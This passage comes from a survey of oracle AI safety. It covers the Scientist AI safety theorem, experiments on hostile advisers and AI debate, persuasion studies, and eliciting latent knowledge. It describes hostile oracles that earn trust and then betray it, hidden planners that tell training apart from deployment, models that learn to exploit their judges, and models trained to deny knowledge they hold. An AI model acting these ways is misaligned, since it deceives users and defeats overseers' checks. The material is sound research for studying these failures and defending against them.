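ν(σ*Q*ₜ | σ*Q*ₜ₋₁) = ν(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁)

where ν is the probability that training moves from one Predictor to the next. In other words, training can't favour a Predictor that leads to heads over an otherwise identical one that leads to tails.

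They illustrate the effect with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly influenced by the published forecasts. A Predictor that satisfies the symmetry has to treat 3 and −3 as mirror images. It can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it could hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. This protection depends on symmetries, and the real world has fewer neat ones than a number line does.

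Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to test from a system's outputs. They also leave for later work how exactly the symmetry relates to the plain-language rule against rewarding consequences.

Training starts from a randomly initialized network, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. This gives up a head start, but Bengio and colleagues say experiments with adapted language models could still provide evidence about the approach.

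### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To define "dangerous", Bengio and colleagues compare a system that uses the Predictor behind its guardrail with one that never answers:

*a*_H(*Q*) = logit *P*ₙ(*H* | use *Q* with its guardrail) − logit *P*ₙ(*H* | never answer)

A negative result counts as 0. The Predictor is dangerous if *a*_H(*Q*) exceeds *A*_safe, a limit that the designers choose. *A*_safe applies to everything the system releases, while α applies to a single answer.

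The theorem uses four more terms:

- 𝒜 is the set of dangerous Predictors.
- νₜ(𝒜) is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after *t* steps of training.
- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any "loss band" before training begins. A loss band contains all the Predictors whose answers are about equally far from the posterior, as measured by the training loss.
- *C*_bad is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any loss band.

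Theorem 5.26 then states:

νₜ(𝒜) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The proof is short. Within each loss band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most *R*_shell, and training multiplies it by at most *C*_bad. The overall probability after training is a weighted average of the fractions in the bands, so it is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. But if training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection. The theorem takes *C*_bad as given and doesn't prove that either number is small, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on the reasons for expecting both to be small.

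### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

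The Scientist AI proposal presents the figures as illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. If one Predictor in a million consistently failed to recognise emotional dependence as harmful, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction would then be about one in a million.

An appendix makes the argument more precise by treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each possible question. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and only 10 matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, those 10 dimensions contain 1% of the total squared error on average, and the probability that they contain at least 10% is below 10⁻³¹. With more questions and the same proportion relevant to the harm, the probability would be even lower.

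Real networks don't make errors in random directions, because the same weights help to answer many different questions. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that are common within a loss band. For the general case, they assume that dangerous Predictors are exponentially rare.

*R*_shell would be difficult to measure. A trained Predictor should end up in a low-loss band, but a random network almost never starts there, so researchers can't generate a few thousand networks and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that they are rare, but couldn't prove it, even if it found none.

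The case for a small *C*_bad is that nothing in training points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only through accidental correlations with something it does reward, such as accuracy. Langosco's argument about hidden planners suggests one such correlation, since dangerous networks may be more common among those that plan. Consequence-invariance removes the direct reward for steering the world, but this correlation could still be strong. Researchers could test whether measurements available during training, such as gradients, predict which networks belong to a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set.

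### Where computation matters

In the Scientist AI design, limited computation is a source of error, although a cap on computation is usually proposed as a safety measure for oracles. The Predictor only approximates the posterior, because no real machine can weigh the enormous number of possible explanations for the data that an exact calculation would involve. More training should bring the approximation closer, and more samples from the Explainer can improve the answer to a particular question.

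*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts the Predictor with systems that maximise a reward. If the reward is a slightly flawed measure of what people want, extra computing power helps such a system exploit the flaw. The Predictor's training has a single best solution, the posterior, so extra computing power should make it both more accurate and safer.

Decisions need a margin to allow for approximation errors. Suppose the engineer will approve a battery only if the posterior probability of a fire is below 1%, and the Predictor is almost always within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior. She should then approve only batteries with a predicted probability below 0.7%. But it is hard to know that the error is 0.3 points, because nobody can calculate the posterior to check. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work.

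The Scientist AI proposal includes a proof that serious overconfidence becomes rare with enough training. For instance, the Predictor would hardly ever give a statement more than a 95% chance of being true when the posterior gave it less than 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, and it doesn't establish how much computation this takes, so we can't use it to determine how reliable a Predictor with a particular budget would be.

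The same convergence would give a simpler safety result that doesn't involve *C*_bad. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, its guarded answers become as safe as those of a system using the exact posterior. The theorem is meant to cover earlier training, which might pass through dangerous Predictors.

The design is compatible with a fixed cap on computation for each question. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and an operator can limit the number of samples from the Explainer. The Predictor's training gives it no incentive to gather more evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Predictor averages over both instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky's argument that question-answering gives rise to a goal of acquiring information.

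### What the argument excludes

The safety argument addresses the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden aims. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or hazards that the data don't reveal. Suppose a new electrolyte releases a poisonous gas, but nothing in the dataset suggests this. The posterior gives the danger a low probability, and so does an accurate Predictor. The theorem's definition of a dangerous Predictor also relies on the posterior, so this Predictor would count as safe.

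The proof also does not cover tampering with the prior or the data, attempts to trick the system with carefully written questions, or interactions between several Predictors. It does not cover misuse either, although the guardrail is meant to reduce it.

The argument also assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but not when someone asks whether their symptoms need emergency treatment. People also still have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that finding a definition that withstands strong optimisation might by itself amount to solving the alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their proposal because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the Predictor's training doesn't optimise for it.

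Small risks can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and these increases were additive, the log-odds would rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The theorem doesn't establish that even a system using the exact posterior would stay below *A*_safe over its whole period of use, so the designers need to show this separately.

Agents that use the Predictor need a separate safety case. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) propose using the Predictor as one layer of supervision for such agents, alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the Predictor could estimate the chances that the patch would fix the problem, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software would compare those estimates with fixed limits before letting the agent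 proceed.

The labelling step is another large gap. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Facts are harder to distinguish from claims than the examples suggest. A battery paper may contain a table of voltages, but readers must trust that the researchers measured them. If the labelling software records the table as fact, the Predictor will treat any fabricated data as certain. If it records such tables as claims, very little outside mathematics and automatic measurement will count as fact. The design favours caution by treating most sources as claims, so the system relies heavily on its ability to infer the truth from what people say.

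### The paper's own objections

One objection to the proposal is that sorting statements into true and false requires taking sides on questions such as whether moral claims can be true at all. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on the truth of "this person said that torture is wrong". Labeling statements of this kind avoids the philosophical dispute, but the design doesn't guarantee that the Predictor will answer moral questions correctly.

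Another objection is that the Predictor's training data will contain few statements labelled as fact outside science and mathematics, so it may not learn what "true" means elsewhere and might instead report what people usually say. The reply is that a single fact can explain many different records. If a compound is flammable, that fact explains the warnings on its packaging, the reports of fires and the laboratory results in several languages. A Predictor that represents the fact can therefore account for the data more simply than one that treats every statement separately.

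This argument seems strongest when there are many independent pieces of evidence about a claim. It is weaker when many people mistakenly believe the claim, because their belief also explains why they repeat it. Bengio and colleagues present the point as an assumption that needs testing.

A further objection comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it represents internally. Experiments on current models show that a model's reports can differ from its internal representations. The reply is that the Explainer has to state its reasoning in ordinary language, and the Predictor has to assign a probability to each statement. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion will tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. But a network could contain information that never appears in its stated reasoning. Bengio and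 colleagues accept that the problem isn't fully solved and rely on the claimed rarity of dangerous Predictors to cover the rest.

The Scientist AI proposal also addresses whether a useful system has to act, since research involves searching databases, running code and choosing experiments. It puts these actions in separate software whose aims people can inspect. This software can look up a document and give it to the Predictor as background, but the Predictor's training never rewards it for what such actions achieve in the world.

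### Is an oracle with an obedient user an agent?

Outside critics have questioned the boundary between the Predictor and an agent. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic gave the example of a program that grades chess moves. If someone always plays the highest-graded move, the program in effect becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. Another participant argued that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice.

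A defender of the proposal replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause particular outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle instead selects its answers by whether they are true. Suppose the engineer rejects any cell that costs more than $100. An agent with the goal of getting its design built would then have a reason to understate the cost, while an honest oracle would report the same cost as it did before she set the limit.

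This reply is convincing for a single answer, but it doesn't cover everything people might do with many answers. Suppose a company's software writes a thousand sales messages, asks the Predictor how likely the engineer is to sign a contract after reading each one, and sends her the message most likely to get her to sign. Even if every prediction is honest, the software has selected the message to change her behaviour. The Predictor's probabilities for different futures and the company's values for ranking those futures together form the kind of score that gives a system goals about the world.

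*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and feeding back the result of each step. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest not letting public users ask about the behaviour of agents. If "agents" included people, this rule would block the sales software and still allow most questions about batteries, but it would also block many useful questions about customers, voters and patients.

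The aims in the sales example belong to the company, and an auditor could find them in the company's software. This is an advantage over a system whose aims are hidden in its weights, but it doesn't help the engineer if nobody audits the company.

### Other outside criticism

The critic who used the chess example also pointed out that several models of the world might fit all the data. A very capable system could choose whichever one gave the answers it preferred, and people might not notice. The exact posterior leaves no such choice, because it averages over the models in fixed proportions. But a Predictor that only approximates the posterior has some freedom within its margin of error, and the theorem relies on dangerous patterns being rare to show that training won't exploit this freedom.

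Another participant thought that if a non-agentic method needs far more computation to reach the same ability, the extra searching could produce agency anyway. As an extreme example, the participant imagined drawing a network's weights at random until the network had a low loss. This method never rewards a network for its effects on the world, but the participant doubted that anyone would consider it safer than ordinary training. The example is closely related to the theorem, since *R*_shell measures how many randomly drawn networks are dangerous at a given loss. Anyone who would distrust a network found this way has a reason to doubt that *R*_shell is small.

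*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises two different concerns. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the research. A guardrail might catch this if the harm were foreseeable, but the danger would then depend on how well people understood the agent.

The post also argues that a system can't learn causes and effects without taking actions, because correlations usually fit more than one causal explanation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that data can't settle some causal questions, such as whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. But the Predictor's data can include experiments by other people, such as clinical trials. A commenter added that some simple assumptions, such as causes coming before effects, also narrow the possibilities. The criticism therefore applies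 mainly to questions that no existing experiment addresses, where someone other than the Predictor would have to run one.

### Progress by December 2026

In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said he was more convinced than ever that people could build completely trustworthy machines that understand the world very well. The published evidence is still almost entirely theoretical. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the proposal, the overview and an experiment on existing language models, but no test of a trained Predictor.

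The experiment examined whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. While a model processed a particular sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its activations or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence the change had affected. They tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, the models could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of change.

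This matters because developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model might use the difference to tell training from real use. A hidden planner would need a clue like this to behave well only in training. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses the clue this way, and it didn't involve the Scientist AI design.

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026).

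Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail only has to judge proposed actions, so its success would be limited evidence about a general oracle that answers people's questions.

Bengio and colleagues suggest more direct tests of whether a Predictor can distinguish truth from common opinion. Researchers could ask the Predictor for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that a particular source would make it, then check that the two differ when they should. They could also rephrase or translate a question and check that the answer stays the same, or test the Predictor on subjects where its training data contained almost nothing labelled as fact.

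## Experiments on people relying on a stronger adviser

A person who consults an oracle usually knows less about the subject than the oracle does, and she may be unable to tell whether its training gave it aims of its own. She might still do better with its advice than without it. To find out when such advice helps, researchers have had people play chess, answer quiz questions and judge debates with advisers, some of whom had instructions to mislead them.

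### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A hostile adviser does the least harm when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but any computer can multiply them in an instant. If the product doesn't match the original number, the user has lost only a little time.

Some answers take too long to check in bulk, so Armstrong suggested thoroughly testing a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the oracle's answers are wrong, the probability that 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.003, so an error rate above 0.3% would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. In general, *n* checks without a failure put the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take about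 three million checks without a failure.

This holds only if the oracle can't predict which answers people will check, and even then a sample is unlikely to catch a rare sabotaged answer. If the oracle sabotages one of 100,000 answers and people check 1,000, they have a 1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 95,000.

In mathematics, a program can check every line of every answer, so nobody has to rely on a sample. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, treats computer algebra systems such as Mathematica as primitive oracles. These programs solve equations and work out integrals, but they don't usually prove their results. A program that simplifies √(*x*²) to *x*, for example, is wrong whenever *x* is negative. Interactive theorem provers accept only steps that follow strictly from stated axioms, but writing a proof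 for one was often harder than doing the mathematics by hand. Sarma and Hay recommended joining the two, so that the algebra system can find a result and the theorem prover can certify it. (AI systems now write many such proofs themselves.)

Sarma and Hay worried about safety because a larger AI system could exploit a flaw in a mathematical oracle to give people answers that were hard to verify. They didn't think the general question-answering systems of the time were good subjects for rigorous analysis, because the systems worked in such different ways. For instance, IBM's Watson processed ordinary language, while Wolfram Alpha relied on a large curated database.

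A checked proof guarantees only its formal statement. The battery engineer could prove that a mathematical model of her cell never overheats, but she would still need to find out whether the real cell behaves like the model.

### Chess with an adviser of unknown loyalty

Most advice comes without a proof. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying such advice through chess, where computers already play far better than people.

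At the start of a game, a random draw gives the player either a friendly oracle, whose goal is for her to win, or a hostile one, whose goal is for her to lose. She knows the odds but not the result of the draw. The odds are bad enough that always ignoring the oracle would be better than always obeying it, so she can benefit from it only by choosing when to follow its advice.

At first the player would also be a machine, so that she and the oracles could learn by playing millions of games. Without advice, she would be about as strong as her opponent, and the oracles would be stronger because they had more computing power. To see whether she was using the advice, researchers would have her choose a move before hearing it. She could then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. The main result would be the lowest chance of the oracle being friendly at which she would still listen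 to it. It would be better news if she still listened at 20% than if she stopped below 40%.

A friendly oracle has a harder job than an ordinary chess program. The best move sometimes looks bizarre to people, so the oracle may have to suggest good moves that also look good to the player. A hostile oracle looks for moves that seem good but turn out badly a few moves later.

Miller and colleagues use two puzzles to explain when an oracle can earn trust. In one, a large prize is behind one of many doors, a small prize is behind another, and nothing is behind the rest. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle begins by naming the door with the large prize. A hostile oracle would never do this, because the player would gain more from the first door than it could make her lose on the second. If she finds the large prize, she can safely follow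 the second suggestion.

The other puzzle adds a trap that goes off only if she opens its door second, and that makes her lose far more than the large prize is worth. A hostile oracle can now benefit from giving her the prize, because she will then trust it and open the trapped door. Both oracles make the same first suggestion, so she learns nothing about the oracle when that suggestion turns out to be right.

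A good record is therefore reassuring only if a hostile oracle would have had to give up too much to build it. A hostile oracle might answer a thousand questions about laptop batteries correctly so that people would later trust it to redesign a power grid.

### The games people played

The closest thing to a test was two games of "deception chess" that members of an online forum played with human advisers in November 2023. Each player heard from one honest adviser and two liars at once. This resembles a variation Miller and colleagues mention, in which friendly and hostile oracles argue in front of the player.

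*Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, describes a player rated roughly 800 to 900 with advisers rated about 1500 to 1600. One adviser was honest and the others were lying. The opponent was a computer program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. The player won after two and a half hours of play and discussion in a group chat, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

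That liar had planned to give good advice, build up trust and betray the player later, but the computer played so badly that the liar never got the chance. At one point the liar made up a danger to the player's queen to talk him out of a move the advisers thought was best. Analysis after the game showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved him from a serious mistake. Later the player rejected a winning idea from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious. He said he had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried hard to work out who was lying. He found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves himself.

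The second game went worse. The player was new to chess and had trouble with the notation, and the advisers were stronger than those in the first game. The honest adviser insisted that a particular capture was a terrible blunder, but the player was running out of time and took a liar's advice. He lost his queen and, soon afterwards, the game. The organiser never arranged a third game. Two games are too few to estimate how often such players win, and the second player's trouble with the notation makes it hard to attribute his loss to the wider gap in skill.

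### Whether people learn whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments on how an adviser's record affects trust. The researchers first had 123 students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard, and the students got only 49% right.

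Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser argued against the student's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

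| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who switched to its answer on the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Half right | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students paid attention to the adviser's record, but not nearly enough. When an adviser is reliably wrong about two-choice questions, it makes sense to pick the other answer, but most students still switched to the adviser's. The always-right group faced something like the trap behind the second door. When their adviser used its good record to argue for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of the 24 students in that situation. Overall, the conversations didn't improve students' answers to the last question, with 51% right before and 47% after. Students were probably easier to persuade than they would have been on firmer beliefs, because the researchers chose a last question that each student felt unsure about.

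Across the experiments, people learned to some extent which advisers were helpful, but only if they found out the correct answers. With this feedback, they followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, they followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. In another experiment, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%).

An oracle's users often don't find out quickly whether its answers were right. If it misled the battery engineer about a cell's lifespan, she might follow much more of its advice before she found out.

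### Why debate might help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another remedy, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose one system gives the weight of a 1,000-part battery pack as 240 kilograms and the other gives it as 212. The engineer doesn't have time to weigh every part, so she asks each system for the weight of the first 500 parts and of the last 500. Since their totals differ, their answers must differ for at least one half. She has them divide that half in two and repeats the process. After at most ten rounds, they disagree about a single part, which she weighs. The honest system wins because its figure for that part is right.

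The honest system only has to add up the weights once, and a liar with a million times the computing power couldn't change what the scale shows. A 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proves a far more general result. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the 2023 paper's protocols let an honest debater succeed with polynomial computation, even against a liar with exponential resources. Polynomial computation grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, while exponential computation can double each time the problem gets slightly bigger. This matters for the feasibility claim because it means an honest oracle with capped computation doesn't automatically lose to a less restricted one.

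The result holds only if the honest debater can work out the answer within its limits, the problem breaks down into steps, and the judge can settle the disputed step. Some arguments don't break down neatly. A liar might produce a long, tangled argument that its opponent knows is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. A 2025 protocol from the same three researchers is meant to reduce this risk.

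Judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with this by stating its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these were 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one check at most 30% of the time and five independent checks at most 0.24% of the time. But if a single failed check were enough to reject a claim, the person's mistakes could also lead them to reject up to 41% of true claims.

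### Debate against a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge questions the adviser. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as advisers and asked about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic airliners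 and images of black holes. Each person judged one question, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Experiment | Advisers | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
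| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, debate helped and a single adviser didn't. The 2025 experiment provides stronger evidence because it has many more judgments and a clear difference between the final scores. In the 2026 experiment, the final scores were nine points apart, which could easily be chance with groups of this size, and the people who saw debates had more room to improve. The results for individual judges are more informative. Debate corrected 19 of them and misled 4, while the single adviser corrected 16 and misled 18. The single adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

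The comparison between debate and a single adviser depends heavily on assigning the adviser the wrong side half the time. In the Covid-19 experiment, people with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, an adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate. Debate is therefore most valuable when a user seriously doubts her oracle, and a usually honest oracle might serve her better alone.

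When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people who had seen the same debate, giving more weight to the more confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% for individuals to 65%. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

These results are consistent with earlier experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard reading questions. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 had better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate had little advantage over simply answering the question. Debate may work partly by giving the judge missing facts. That would help an engineer who hasn't read the chemistry literature, but it would be less useful for spotting a subtle flaw in a design she has in front of her.

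### When the judge is also a machine

AI companies would like weaker models to do some of the judging, because people are slow and expensive. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Elasky and colleagues may have found part of the reason. They had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judge its solutions. Unlike the human experiments, theirs did not require the stronger model to defend an answer that conflicted with its own. Adding a critic improved the weaker model's judgments in three of five pairs of models. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve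 the judgments, so a single critique may be enough. The evidence for these conditions comes from only five pairs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate for training as well as for judging. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution deserved a reward. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the stronger model's accuracy peaked at about 75% and didn't decline afterwards. The peak was 73% without a critic and 77% when rewards were based on the correct answers.

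The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also made it harder for the critic to explain a real error.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Outside a formal debate, an oracle's user usually hears only one side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how persuasive such conversations are in three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the person.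 The methods worked by helping models produce more information quickly. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

This is a warning for anyone who trains an oracle on how convincing its users find it. (Flattery was also the tactic most closely associated with success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and it is a form of sycophancy.)

However, false claims don't always persuade better than true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model, which argued either for or against it. People rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The vast majority of the theories were false.

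| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the model was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model's arguments as stronger, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more. But instructing the model to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and made little difference to the correcting effect.

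Even the accurate version raised belief somewhat, mostly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. An oracle that never states a falsehood could still mislead the engineer, for instance by reporting every test a supplier's cell passed and omitting the one in which it caught fire. Randomly checking individual sentences would not reveal the omission, because each sentence would be true.

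When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Newer models were also told to argue for a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 increased belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

Warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports trials in which reading a general warning beforehand gave people some protection against a model that tried to change their views. But a user can't count on a warning about a particular answer, because there may be nobody else who knows that it is misleading.

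### Advisers far beyond their users

All these experiments use questions that somebody can already answer, because otherwise the researchers couldn't score the results. So they can show how a student copes with an adviser that knows more physics than she does, but they can't directly show how people would cope with one that knew more physics than anyone.

The deception was also simple. The researchers decided when the advisers would lie, often on half the questions, and most conversations lasted only minutes. A capable hostile oracle could choose when to lie. It might answer correctly for years, then lie once, on a question where the stakes were high and checking was slow. Checking a sample of its answers would probably miss that lie, and the oracle's record would make people more likely to believe it.

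A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues measured how often weaker AI models successfully oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate did best in that study for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system got stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, although an extra round of debate could make up for this. In both studies, the gaps in ability were between existing models.

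Miller and colleagues say their chess proposal wouldn't prepare people for an oracle that could manipulate them into acting against their own interests. It could still test a much wider gap in skill between adviser and user than anyone tried in 2023, because chess programs play far better than grandmasters and a program can determine afterwards whether almost any piece of advice was good.

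## Experiments on whether trained models answer honestly

A user who has no second adviser and can't check an answer has to rely on the system itself. Researchers can now use chat models to test how reliable such a system is. Before these models were in wide use, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues compared language models with oracles in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), because both act mainly by producing text. The 2012 analysis had assumed an oracle of at least human intelligence. They dropped that assumption, which let them discuss the risks of systems that already existed.

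A model might mislead the battery engineer for three different reasons. Suppose she asks whether a cell will overheat during fast charging.

| Failure | What the model represents internally | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No good estimate of the temperature | A confident guess |
| Dishonesty | The cell will probably overheat | "It's safe", because a supplier's instructions favour that answer |
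| Reward-seeking | Which answer a grader or user will approve of | That answer, whether or not it is true |

Better data can correct a model's ignorance but not its dishonesty. Reward-seeking is the hardest failure to notice because a reward-seeking model answers correctly wherever correct answers win approval, so it could pass every accuracy test its developers can grade.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

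Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the Scientist AI proposal leaves partly unsolved, is hardest when people can't check a model's answer from outside. Suppose a model monitors the engineer's test bench. A temperature sensor has come loose and shows a normal reading, but a slight dip in voltage indicates to the model that the cell is overheating. The engineer, who sees only the temperature reading, asks whether the cell is overheating.

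*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of model that might answer her, using terms from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others. A "direct translator" reports what it represents, so it answers yes. A "human simulator" works out what a person with the available evidence would conclude, so it answers no.

Training may not favour the direct translator. If people label 10,000 training answers correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score. If 100 of the labels are wrong because the labellers trusted loose sensors, the human simulator repeats those mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900, so training favours the human simulator.

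Researchers have created a gap between what a model knows and what it answers by training "quirky" models to give wrong answers to certain questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises this work as showing that linear probes, simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity, could recover correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) describes a later test of three open models on 1,200 factual questions from the quirky-model work. The test counts false alarms as well as recovered answers, which matters because a detector that flagged every answer would catch every lie but also flag every honest answer.

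Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers then tried to get each model to reveal its secret. In the most effective techniques, they wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which didn't require access to the network's internals.

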